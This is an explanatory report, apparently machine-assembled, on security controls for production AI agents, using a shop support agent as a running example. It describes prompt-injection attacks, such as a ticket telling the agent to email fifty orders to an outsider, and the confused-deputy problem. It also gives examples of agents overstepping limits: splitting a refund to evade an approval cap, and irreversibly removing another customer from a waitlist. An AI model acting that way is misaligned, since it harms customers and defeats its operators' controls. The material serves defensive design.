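# Minimum security requirements for production AI agents: SOC 2 attestation, encryption, role-based access, isolated execution and audit trails

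## How AI agents fail and what the five requirements are

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and update business records. Before buying or deploying one, many ask for the same five things: a SOC 2 report (an accountant's opinion on a supplier's security controls), encryption, role-based access, isolated execution and an audit trail. Engineers and auditors developed all five before AI agents existed, for programs that follow a fixed path and the people who log in to them, and agents don't fit well into either category.

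### The agent loop

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Take an online shop with a customer-support agent that reads tickets (the messages customers send in), queries a customer database, issues refunds and sends email. One ticket goes through it like this:

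1. A ticket arrives. The scaffolding assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the shop's standing instructions, the ticket, any notes from earlier conversations and a description of each tool.
2. The model produces text. It may be a reply to the customer, or it may be a tool call, meaning a request to another program, such as "look up order 4471".
3. The scaffolding attaches a credential to the call (a key or token that the database accepts as proof of permission) and sends it.
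4. The database returns the order. The scaffolding adds the result to the context and runs the model again, and this time the output may be a call to the refund tool.
5. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The model itself has no power over the database or the money; that power lies in the credentials. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), a comparison of ways to enforce policy on agents, says of the model, "Its output is a proposal; it confers no authority." But if the scaffolding forwards every well-formed call without checking it, the model's proposals take effect as actions. The context is also a weak spot, because the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket reach the model as one run of text, and the format doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the instructions and treat the ticket only as information.

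With an ordinary refund form, a programmer writes the steps in advance (check the order, check the date, pay), and a tester can check every branch. The agent's model generates new steps for each ticket. According to a checklist on the developer site DZone, agents in production still need identity, authorization, audit and rollback, as traditional systems do, but operators can no longer assume that the same code and input will produce the same output. A successful test of the agent on Monday is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave on Tuesday than the same test of the form would be.

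An AI support agent needs more controls than an employee's account provides, even though a human support worker also improvises and has access to customer records and refunds. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents as "highly privileged and externally influenceable execution entities", and outsiders can influence them in ways that would not work as well on employees. Employees do fall for fraudulent emails, but most people who get a stranger's letter demanding the customer list know that a stranger wrote it, while an agent may not. Fooling one employee also doesn't mean the same message will fool the others, whereas an agent may process thousands of tickets with the same model and instructions, so wording that works once will probably work again. Cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) similarly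 wrote in joint guidance that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents, as quoted in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls without help and be able to change things in its environment. Six of the products start on an event such as a new email and run with no human involved during the task. HubSpot's Breeze, a builder for business agents, requires human approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. The shop's agent is of this kind, since it starts whenever a new ticket arrives.

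### Five threats

NIST sorts the risks specific to agents into attacks through malicious data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still do damage. It leaves out the risks that agents share with other software, such as a faulty login system, but a buyer has to consider those too because the agent runs on ordinary databases and servers. Together, these risks amount to five threats.

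Theft of stored data or keys is the oldest kind of failure. An intruder might copy a backup of the shop's customer database or find the refund system's key in a configuration file. An agent gives intruders more to steal, because its logs and saved conversations hold customer details and sometimes credentials.

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. A ticket about a late parcel might end with a paragraph, written as a note from management, that tells the support system to look up the last fifty orders and email them to an outside address "for audit". The attacker needs only the ability to write to customer support, not a password or a bug in the code. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Five Eyes guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), describes a similar case in which a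 phishing email causes an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware.

Overreach means that an agent does more than it was authorised to do, with no attacker involved. Suppose the shop's instructions require a supervisor's approval for refunds above $200, but the refund tool accepts any amount. A customer wants $350 back for a faulty mixer, and the agent issues two refunds of $175. Security researchers call this specification gaming, where an action meets the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose. ASD (2026) described a real case in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its own user wanted, and then could not reverse the removal.

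Data can leak between customers at two levels. Inside the shop, the agent may paste one buyer's address into an email to another. If the shop rents its agent from a vendor that serves hundreds of businesses (the vendor's "tenants"), a shared memory or search index may also return another business's records. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* lists access to another tenant's data among an attacker's aims, but a cache fault can cause the same leak by accident.

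The remaining threat is a compromised supplier or tool. The shop probably wrote neither the model nor the connector that sends its email. If an update to that connector starts copying every message to someone else's server, the agent will keep working normally. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that trust has to extend beyond the agent's own code because components from different suppliers shape its behaviour. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for plugging in tools. A business that deploys an agent usually cannot inspect the underlying model.

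### The confused deputy and the risky combination

Prompt injection is a new form of the confused deputy problem, in which someone misuses a program's legitimate power to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after a compiler that had permission to write to a computer system's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The commentary *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own* says the Five Eyes guidance applies the term to agents and lists it among the risks of excessive privilege.

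In the shop, the deputy is the support agent. The attacker has no right to read other people's orders, but the agent does. When the agent sends a query, the database finds its credential valid and returns the records. The access check works as designed, but it identifies only the program making the query, not the person the program is acting for. Whoever takes over an agent inherits its privileges, so the damage depends on how much the agent can do.

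An AI agent is especially dangerous when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The software developer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out through the external channel. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

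The support agent has all three because it must read tickets from strangers, look up customer records and send email. Letting it write only to the person who opened the ticket would not be enough, because that person may be the attacker. An injected ticket can also do harm without all three. For example, it could persuade an agent with a refund tool to issue a fraudulent refund, which requires no private data or outgoing message.

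### The five requirements

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on whether a service provider's controls meet the Trust Services Criteria. These criteria, published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), describe the outcomes that controls should achieve for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operate over a period. The criteria may soon change. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported in October that the institute had opened a public consultation on revising them.

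Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Buyers ask for data to be encrypted both "at rest" (on disks and in backups) and "in transit" (crossing a network). For an agent, the encrypted data should include its prompts and logs.

Role-based access control gives permissions to named roles and assigns users or agents to those roles. The shop might create a support role that can read orders and issue refunds but cannot change prices. Roles are one way to apply least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the permissions its task needs.

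Isolated execution, or sandboxing, restricts an agent or its tools to listed files, processes and network addresses. It is meant to limit the damage once something has gone wrong. Egress control, the part that addresses data theft, limits the network destinations to which an isolated program can send data.

An audit trail records who or what took each action, when, under whose authority and with what result. Authority is harder to record for an agent because, for example, the shop's agent acts on a customer's request, under the shop's instructions and with its own credential. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) also calls for recording which policy allowed the action, which data or memory it touched and which human approval it required. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that the log should be tamper-evident and cover delegation, where one agent hands work to another.

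Encryption, role-based access, isolation and audit trails are technical controls, which in auditing means mechanisms meant to reduce a stated risk. They act on the system while it runs. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion about controls and doesn't prevent anything by itself. It also overlaps with the other four requirements. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), which tests AI-written code against the SOC 2 criteria, matches one criterion to encryption and key protection, another to role-based access and least privilege, and another to monitoring. A buyer who asks for all five is therefore asking for some mechanisms and also for an accountant's opinion of them.

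### Where the list comes from

No single law or standard sets these five requirements as the minimum for an agent. The list comes from the way large organisations buy software. Staufer and colleagues, academics who don't sell compliance services, found documented compliance standards, such as SOC 2 or the security standard ISO 27001, for 25 of their 30 agents. Only 15 referred to an AI safety framework. They observe that enterprise platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lists SOC 2 among its certifications and limits the agent's behaviour mainly through tool permissions and user roles. The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, so it is good evidence of what suppliers advertise to buyers but weaker evidence of what buyers write into contracts.

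On the buyers' side, FedRAMP (2025), the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, prioritises AI services that meet criteria including role-based access control and guaranteed separation of customer data. These criteria concern conversational AI rather than agents. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that companies now use SOC 2 to screen suppliers early, often without requesting the report, but it relies on a single executive at a managed-services firm. The headline figure in *98% of Buyers Will Ask About Your AI Agents at Renewal* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) comes from a survey of 150 IT decision makers. The figure warrants caution because the survey appears to be Okta's, and Okta sells identity software for agents.

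Some of the five requirements appear together in published papers. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) notes that the agent platform Kore.ai lists role-based access and comprehensive audit logs as core features. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), which covers agents that help release software, comes closest to the full set. It calls for isolated environments, encryption, auditability, and role-based access for both humans and agents, and it cites SOC 2 as the standard these measures align with.

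Isolation is the least established of the five requirements in practice. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing documented for only nine of the 30 agents. Yet *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, which bases its recommendations on attacks on working agents, lists sandboxing first among its foundational controls. The others are fine-grained access control, cleaning of inputs and outputs, and logging and monitoring. The list leaves out SOC 2 and encryption, and the paper calls role-based access "insufficient" for agents. Buyers and penetration testers evidently start from different lists, so it is worth asking what each requirement could do about each threat.

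| Threat | Encryption and role-based access | Isolated execution and audit trail | SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of stored data or keys | Does encryption help if the thief also has the key? How much does one stolen credential open? | Can an intruder reach the keys from inside the sandbox? | Did the accountant examine the agent's logs and backups? |
| Prompt injection | Can a role block a call that the agent may legitimately make? | Can egress control help when sending email is the agent's job? | Do the criteria require any test for it? |
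| Overreach | Can a role express "no more than $200 per customer"? | Does a record help once the money has gone? | Does the opinion cover what the agent does, or only who can log in? |
| Leakage between customers | Does one role for the whole agent defeat the separation? | Does the sandbox separate customers, or only machines? | Which tenants' data did the examination cover? |
| Compromised supplier or tool | What can the connector decrypt, and with whose permissions? | Would the trail show a copied email? | Does the vendor's report extend to the vendor's own suppliers? |

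## What encryption and role-based access can stop by design

An AI agent has to read data to do its work. Encrypted data must be decrypted first, and whoever controls the agent can then read it too. Encryption therefore helps against theft but does very little about prompt injection or overreach by the agent.

### Who each kind of encryption locks out

When the shop's support agent looks up an order, the request and the answer cross a network. TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that secures web pages, encrypts this traffic between two endpoints and lets the caller check that it has reached the right server. Someone on the path between them, such as an attacker who has tampered with a router, sees only scrambled data. But the data is readable at both endpoints. The model provider's servers must decrypt each prompt because a hosted model computes on readable text. The connector that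 sends the shop's email is also an endpoint, so TLS can't protect the data it handles from an attacker who has compromised the connector.

Encryption at rest makes a stolen backup of the customer database unreadable without the key. It doesn't stop an intruder who logs in to the running database, because the database decrypts records for any query made with a valid credential. Agents also copy customer data into logs, saved conversations and search indexes, and encrypting the main database doesn't protect those copies.

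Encryption depends on key management. If a stolen backup contains its own key, the thief can decrypt it. Large systems therefore keep keys in a separate service, which decrypts data only for listed identities and records each use. A vendor that serves many businesses can also give each one its own key. If a fault then returns another business's record, the program handling the request can't decrypt it, provided that the program is allowed to use only the current customer's key. Separate keys don't protect text that the vendor has already decrypted and stored in a shared cache.

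Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the cloud provider's administrators and other programs on the machine can't read it. The hardware also produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded, called an attestation, and a key service can refuse keys to any machine with the wrong measurement. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes using this for cloud agents, so that an attacker who alters the agent's software image gets no keys, but the design has not yet been built. The measurement can't detect instructions injected through a ticket, because they change only the text the software reads and not the software itself.

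Even if the shop uses all of this encryption, it won't stop the ticket that tells the agent to email fifty orders to an outside address. The ticket arrives over TLS, and the scaffolding decrypts it like any other. The agent queries the database with a valid credential, the database decrypts fifty orders, and the agent emails them out. TLS even protects the stolen orders on their way to the attacker's mail server. Encryption doesn't stop overreach either, because the two $175 refunds for the mixer travel over encrypted connections with a valid key.

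### Keeping keys away from the model

An agent's keys need more protection than most of its data because a stolen key works without the agent. Most keys are bearer credentials, which anyone holding them can use from any machine until they expire or someone revokes them. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that an agent holding such a key can reveal it as well as use it, although its work only requires using it.

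*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key leaks after someone pastes it into a prompt or a tool's configuration. It then spreads to conversation history, logs, memory and generated code, until an injected instruction or an ordinary model error discloses it, possibly long afterwards. A key can also leak without being in the prompt. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials, so that an injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment".

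A credential broker puts the key out of the agent's reach. With a broker, the support agent's refund call goes like this:

1. The model produces a request that names the refund service and the order but contains no key.
2. The scaffolding sends the request to the broker, a separate program that the agent's code can call but can't inspect or change.
3. The broker compares the destination, and sometimes the type of request, with rules that an administrator wrote.
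4. If the request passes, the broker takes the key from an encrypted store, adds it and forwards the request.
5. The refund service's response goes back to the agent without the key.

Anthropic uses this arrangement for Claude in Slack. Administrators can restrict each credential to one host, one path or read-only requests, and the broker blocks requests to any host they haven't listed.

Some kinds of key never need to leave the place where they are stored. Docker's *Credentials* describes a sandbox whose programs can have the host computer sign data with a private key but can't read or copy the key. Ganesan's design would extend this to every service an agent uses, with one key per service in secure hardware. The software that runs the agent would take the service's address from the live connection, so the model couldn't supply a false one. If an attacker lured the agent to a fake site,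 the agent would have no key for that site.

Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic. A logged-in request to GitHub succeeded, while searches of the sandbox's environment variables, files and outgoing headers found no key. Three test sites that echo back whatever they receive showed none either. All 16 checks passed, which is decent evidence that the mechanism works as described, though 16 checks by the vendor can't rule out leaks by untested routes, such as redirects. One connector didn't work because the broker put the key in a header and the service expected it elsewhere in the request.

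A broker keeps the key secret, but an injected agent can still ask the broker to use it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, concedes that an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to the broker's interface. That broker limits the rate, destination and size of requests, which slows abuse, but it can't tell a proper refund from a fraudulent one. Kenney and colleagues scored threats from 1 to 25 before and after adding their broker. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4 and the score for prompt injection from 25 to 12, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but their order makes sense because hiding a key doesn't reduce what it can do.

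Common practice lags behind these controls. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys in unencrypted environment variables, which other programs under the same account can often read. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of these, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access through tokens instead of passwords.

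### Placeholders in place of real values

In Docker's sandbox, the variable that should hold a key contains a placeholder, which is a dummy value such as "proxy-managed". Software that requires a key to be set can therefore still run, and a proxy outside the sandbox writes the real key into the request.

The same idea can hide customer data from the company that runs the model. *SlotGuard* (2026) replaces private values in an agent's transcript with typed labels before the transcript leaves the local machine. The shop's model might receive "CUSTOMER_1 wants a refund on ORDER_7" and return a tool call that uses the same labels. Trusted local software then restores the real values before the call runs. This hides the private values from the model provider and anyone who steals its logs, which TLS can't do.

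*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) warns that a single missed name or identifier defeats pseudonymisation, and that details such as a job title and a town may identify someone even when the name is gone. Tickets often contain such details.

Placeholders also give only limited protection against prompt injection. If the agent follows an injected instruction to email CUSTOMER_1's address to a stranger, the software that restores real values will fill in the address just before the email goes out. That software therefore has to check the destination. Docker's proxy does this for keys by tying each one to a domain, but its experimental option for custom secrets substitutes the real value anywhere in a request to that domain. If the site has public comments, an injected agent could post the placeholder as a comment, and the proxy would apparently publish the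 key. Docker recommends the ordinary method, which writes the key only into a header, wherever it is available.

### How role-based access control works

Access control limits what a program may do once it has a valid key. The usual formal definition of role-based access is in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001). NIST dates the first formal model to 1992 and lists a 2012 revision as the current standard.

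The core model starts from a set of users, a set of roles and a set of permissions, where a permission is approval to perform an operation (such as "read") on an object (such as "orders"). Two relations connect them:

- UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, which lists the roles each user has.
- PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, which lists the permissions each role has.

A user works in a session s, with some or all of their roles switched on. The permissions available in the session are the union of the permissions of those roles:

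permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }

The system allows a request if the permission it needs is in that set and refuses it otherwise. In the shop, UA pairs the support agent with the support role, and PA gives that role "read orders" and "issue refunds". PA does not give the role "change prices", so the system refuses every attempt by the agent to change a price.

This definition does not cover amounts, purposes or past actions. A programmer could create an operation called "refund up to $200" and add it to the role, but the agent could still refund $350 in two calls, because each call is checked separately. Ferraiolo and colleagues also define a user as a human being. They mention "intelligent autonomous agents" as a possible extension but leave them out for simplicity.

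### Where roles fit agents badly

A role grants more access than a single task needs. A support worker needs access to all 200,000 customer records because any customer might call, but one ticket usually concerns one customer. Companies have accepted this gap because people read slowly and can lose their jobs for browsing. Neither restraint applies to an agent, which can run thousands of queries an hour. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports that, in a test on synthetic office tasks, role limits alone removed 27.9% of the exposure created by granting every permission, while role and task limits together removed 84.4%.

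Making roles narrower can create too many of them to manage. *LLMAC* (2026) lists this "role explosion" among the known drawbacks of role-based access, and a separate role for each of the shop's customers would mean 200,000 roles. In practice, roles are usually too broad. *AC4A* (2026) describes current agents as having either full access to a resource or none.

Agents also run on borrowed credentials. A developer in a hurry gives the agent their own login or a key that several programs already share. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running agents, acknowledges that its tool servers use the developer's credentials by default, and that these often grant more access than a production agent should have. The agent then has all the developer's roles, including those unrelated to its job. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, adds that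 services often log such an agent's actions as if the user had taken them. If 3,000 records leave under Priya's account, the shop can't tell whether Priya or the agent took them, and disabling the account locks out both.

The hardest problem is that an agent can use a permitted action to do something it shouldn't. Red Hat describes an agent that charged $4,000 to the wrong customer's billing account. The agent had permission to use the billing service, and the model picked a plausible but wrong account number. Any role that let the agent charge accounts would have allowed the mistake. Red Hat doesn't name the company, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence, but this kind of error is familiar.

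Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, show how a system can fail to enforce a correct policy even when every component works as designed. In their example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that means only "may send mail", so the mail server would accept it even if the agent sent the summary to Bob. To avoid this, the effects the credentials allow must all fall within the effects the policy allows, so the recipient and the content must be carried through to the final check.

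### How much damage each limit allows

The choice of limit can change the possible loss by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that on a normal day the shop's agent handles 2,000 tickets and issues 100 refunds averaging $40. One ticket contains an injected instruction, and the agent follows it completely.

| Limit on the agent | Most that the injected ticket can reach |
|---|---|
| Support role, no other limit | 200,000 customer records |
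| Support role, 100 records an hour | 2,400 records a day |
| Credential for the ticket's customer only | 1 customer record |
| $200 per refund, at 10 refunds a minute | $120,000 an hour |
| $200 per refund and $6,000 a day in total | $6,000 a day |
| $200 a day for the ticket's customer only | $200 a day |

A cap per refund does little by itself, because the agent can repeat the call. A limit of 50 steps per ticket would limit the loss from one ticket to $10,000, but the attacker can send another ticket. The daily cap stops the agent after 30 refunds of $200, or about three minutes. The hourly limit on records must count records rather than queries, since one query can return the whole table.

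These limits also get in the way of ordinary work. Refunds normally total $4,000 a day, which is under the $6,000 cap. But if a product recall brings in 200 requests at the usual average, the total is $8,000, and staff will have to process the last quarter by hand. Losses can also add up under a daily cap until someone notices, so three unnoticed days cost $18,000. If the counter resets at midnight, $12,000 can go out within a few minutes, which a rolling 24-hour window would prevent.

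All copies of the agent have to share one count. If the shop runs five copies and each keeps its own count, the real cap is $30,000. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent check the shared limit and reserve part of it in one indivisible step before it acts, so that two agents can't both claim the last $200. Retries also need care. Ordinary software repeats a failed request with the same identifier, so the service can recognise the duplicate. An agent that gets no answer may try again with a different amount or tool, and the service may then pay twice.

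The figure of one record holds only if the shop knows who opened the ticket. If it trusts an email's sender address, an attacker can impersonate one victim after another. An attacker who takes over the agent's software, rather than a single conversation, could also collect the records of everyone who writes in, up to 2,000 a day, or 1% of the customer base.

### Narrower controls and their costs

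An agent with its own account or short-lived certificate doesn't need to borrow an employee's, so administrators can limit it, see its actions and switch it off without changing any employee's access. Somebody must then create, review and delete each account, and South warns that vendors are building agent identity systems that don't work together. A separate identity can also recreate the confused deputy problem. By default, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can call on Anthropic's Claude in the channels where it works, and Claude uses its own accounts there. An employee without access to the sales database could therefore ask an agent with access for the data, unless an administrator restricts the channel or the members. South advises keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output.

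Delegated authority goes further, because the credential identifies both the agent and the person it is acting for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) specifies a way to do this. For example, when a customer named Maria logs in and opens a ticket, the scaffolding sends an authorization server one token that identifies Maria (the subject) and another that identifies the agent (the actor), and asks for permission to read orders at the orders service. The server can reply with a new token that contains both identities, works only at that service and expires soon, after one minute in the specification's example. The orders service can then return only what Maria and the agent are both allowed to see, so instructions injected into Maria's ticket cannot get the agent anyone else's orders.

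Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user and the agent becomes "indistinguishable" from her. The standard permits both, so a supplier that "supports token exchange" may still be logging the agent as Maria. McGuinness (2026) writes in a draft standard, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that OAuth still has no consistent way to record an agent acting for a user. Delegation also needs a user who has logged in, so it can't be used for most tickets that arrive by email. South notes that no popular protocol supports one agent acting for several people with different permissions.

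Revocation is another weak point because, under the token exchange standard, cancelling Maria's original token doesn't automatically cancel a token the server has already issued from it. Short lifetimes help, but an agent can take many actions in a minute. South suggests limiting the number of times a credential will work, so the possible damage is known even when revocation is late.

A task-scoped credential is a short-lived key that is valid only for the resources and actions of one task. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends such keys because an attacker who hijacks the agent through prompt injection gets few permissions and little time to use them. The shop can set the scope from the customer's account number before the model reads the ticket, so nothing in the text can widen it. That works because support tickets are predictable, but an agent that investigates suspected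 fraud may not know which accounts it needs until it has looked at some of them. Noyan used a small language model to predict permissions from a description of each task, and the predictions left out at least one needed permission for 21% of tasks. The model can also predict too many permissions if an attacker has influenced the description.

An agent can have too much access even when its permissions exactly match its plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for writing a report, one that processes approved records locally and one that sends a larger set to an outside analysis service. A system that grants only the access the second plan requires follows least privilege but still discloses far more data than the report needs. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first look for a plan that fits its existing, limited permissions and ask for more only if there isn't one.

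Attribute-based access control makes each decision from facts about the request as well as the role of whoever is making it. For the shop, a rule might allow a refund if all of these hold:

- the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket
- the amount is no more than the customer paid
- the customer's refunds in the last 24 hours, including this one, come to no more than $200

This would have caught the split refund for the mixer. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that needs around ten lines of changes to an existing agent. Writing the rules takes longer, and someone has to update them as the business changes. The facts that the rules check must also come from the shop's own systems. If the model supplies the customer number, the attacker can influence the check.

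Information-flow rules control where data can go after the agent has read it. The system labels each value with its source and restrictions, carries the labels through the agent's work and checks them before data leaves. The shop could label every address with the customer it belongs to and let the email tool send it only to that customer, which would stop the agent from emailing one customer's address to another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines attribute-based rules with a graph of these flows, partly to catch one agent misusing another's privileges.

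Labels accumulate when an agent combines data. A summary of fifty tickets carries fifty customers' restrictions, so the agent can't send it to anyone until some rule lifts them, and each such rule could let data leak. Limiting the form of untrusted text doesn't solve this either. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft is approved for release. The wrong source could still get a confidential document released by answering "yes".

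Human approval can catch a forbidden purpose that no rule covers, but it uses up people's attention. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds, and warns that people faced with so many requests start approving them by reflex. A supervisor who spent two minutes on each of the shop's 100 daily refunds would need three hours and twenty minutes a day. Reviewing only refunds above $200 takes far less time, but an injected agent can keep every refund at $199, so the threshold also needs a daily cap.

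The approval screen should show the supervisor the order and the amount as they appear in the shop's records, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls any summary it writes. In Ganesan's design, the approver signs one exact action, and nobody can reuse the signature for another. An approval can also become outdated, so the system should check again if, for example, the customer's address changes after a supervisor approves an email but before the agent sends it.

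### Why roles are still worth having

Some penetration testers call role-based access insufficient for agents, and the figures for the support role suggest they are right. But most of the narrower controls rely on information that may be wrong, such as a prediction of what the task requires or a label on a piece of text. A role check needs only a list of each account's roles and a list of each role's permissions. If the support role can't change prices, no wording in a ticket will let the agent change them through that account, no matter which model the shop uses or how badly the model behaves. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends using roles as an upper bound and scoping each task within it. A mistake in the scoping then exposes no more than the role allows.

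Roles are also easy to review. Ferraiolo and colleagues require any system that follows their model to be able to list the roles assigned to each user. Listing the permissions of each role is optional in their standard, so a buyer should ask for it. A manager can read through ten roles in an afternoon. When a system issues 2,000 task credentials a day, there are too many to read, so the reviewer has to examine the program that issues them.

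Role-based access also allows separation of duty, which stops any one user from holding conflicting roles. The shop could have one role that requests large refunds and another that approves them, and forbid any account to hold both. Ferraiolo and colleagues explain that fraud then requires collusion, and that organisations make collusion less likely by choosing people with different skills or interests. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same ticket lack that difference, so one injected paragraph might manipulate both. The approving role should go to a person, or to a simple program that reads the order but not the ticket.

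## What isolated execution and audit trails can do by design

Roles and credentials limit what an agent can do in other systems, but not what its own software can do on the computer where it runs. Suppose the shop lets its support agent write and run small programs, for example to add up a customer's past orders. Those programs can open any file and contact any address that the agent's account can. The chip maker NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents work this way, running tools with all the permissions of the person who started them. Isolation removes most of that access. An audit trail helps the shop find out what happened, but doesn't restrict access.

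### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

A program reaches files, memory and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) groups sandboxes by whether their security boundary lies in the host computer's kernel, in a language runtime, or in a separate kernel for each sandbox.

The lightest method runs the program on the host's kernel, which refuses some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp limits which system calls a program can make, Landlock limits which files it can open, and namespaces give it a private view of resources such as the process list and the network. *Sandlock* (2026) describes such a tool, which needs no administrator rights and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. A container adds a packaged set of files, so the program appears to have a machine to itself. But all the containers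 on a machine share one kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single kernel flaw is enough for a program to escape.

WebAssembly is a program format that a runtime executes inside another program. The code can call only the functions that the runtime gives it, so a tool with no file function can't open files. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between a container and the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on hardware simulated by a program called the monitor. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and has less code that could contain a flaw.

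| Method | Shared with the host | What a flaw exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, plus any files and network access the rules leave open | A kernel flaw exposes the host; a gap in the rules exposes whatever the agent's account can reach | Almost no speed, but someone has to maintain the rules |
| Container | The kernel | The host and its other containers | Building and updating the packaged files |
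| WebAssembly | The runtime and the program around it | That program's memory, files and keys | Developers must compile each tool for it |
| gVisor-style kernel | A small part of the host's kernel | A restricted process on the host; going further takes another flaw | Slower file and network access, and some software won't run |
| MicroVM | The processor and a small monitor | The host and its other microVMs | A short boot and memory for another kernel |
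| Full virtual machine | The processor and a larger monitor | The host and its other virtual machines | The slowest start and a whole operating system to update |

The table's order is a rough ranking. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but says process restrictions such as those built into macOS are hard to rank because their position depends on the expected attacker and on how well the developers built each one.

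*Caging the Agents* puts gVisor's overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. It describes both as acceptable because each model call takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Anthropic rates gVisor's overhead as medium to high. These judgments are compatible because a support agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, while an agent that compiles software may read thousands of files.

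MicroVMs are also faster and lighter than their reputation suggests. According to a Docker blog, Firecracker, a widely used microVM monitor, has a boot time of 125 milliseconds and under 5 MB of overhead. If the shop started a fresh microVM for each of its 2,000 daily tickets, the boots would take a total of 250 seconds a day. Preparing the software takes longer. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a Firecracker system whose full test takes 28.5 seconds, including the download of the software image, the boot and 13 checks. Operators can hide this delay by keeping a few prepared sandboxes ready.

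*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends gVisor or lightweight virtual machines for agents that run code they have generated. A support agent that uses only fixed tools, such as "look up order", never runs such code. If the shop doesn't need code execution, removing it is cheaper and safer than isolating it.

### Four boundaries to check separately

A microVM with an open network connection keeps the agent away from the host's disk but lets it send out anything in the sandbox. Prasakis therefore treats the host and network boundaries separately. A business that holds keys and serves many customers needs to check four boundaries: files, network, credentials and other customers.

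The sandbox should hold only the files the task needs. Ghosh's system copies a project into the microVM but leaves out files that usually contain keys. The agent works on the copy, and its changes come back as a list of edits. A separate program then decides on every file before any edit reaches the original.

Network egress control works best when it blocks every destination by default and allows only a short list. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* uses this approach in its reference design. In Ghosh's system, the microVM has no network card, so all traffic must go through a program on the host that checks each destination. The program refuses internal network addresses even if an administrator has listed one by mistake. A connection to an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

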